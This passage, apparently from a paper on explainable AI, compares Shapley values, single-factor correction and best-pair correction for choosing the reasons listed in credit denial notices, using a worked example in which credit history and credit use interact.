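| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
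| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. In the formula above, this notice has a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.43 for a notice that lists the two interacting factors. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either delinquency or inquiries would. If the record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

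Shapley values count the joint effect of 4 only once, which supports using them if a "principal reason" is a factor with a large share of the responsibility for the score. The rules don't define the term that way, and they neither specify how to treat joint effects nor require lenders to state how much each factor contributed. The educational purpose is a reason not to divide the joint effect, because dividing it can push a factor off the list even though correcting that factor alone would remove the whole effect. The anti-discrimination purpose may be another, since a factor that lets discrimination into the decision could drop off the list in the same way.

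Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not always work. Shanklin and colleagues note that if either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives no weight to either. In their own example, this method would name credit history and credit use, but correcting both lowers the score by only 4, compared with 5.5 for delinquency and inquiries. For an applicant who can correct two factors, a third reasonable criterion is to choose the pair whose correction lowers the score most. This produces a third notice, naming delinquency and one of the interacting factors, for a drop of 7.

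The case study supports a borderline reference, but it leaves open how to treat interactions and leaves the choice of assessment and combination rule for later. Shanklin and colleagues ask evaluators to publish these choices with their reasons, so that others can challenge them. Sarpong and Commey similarly propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind the attributions themselves, such as the reference and the meaning of an absent feature.

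In this example, a lender could avoid the conflict by treating credit history and credit use as one factor. The combined factor has a Shapley value of 4, and correcting it lowers the score by 4. All three criteria then select the combined factor and delinquency. The notice would have to tell the applicant that correcting either part is enough, which the rules don't require. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* studies disagreements between methods when features form groups, as credit history and credit use do here.
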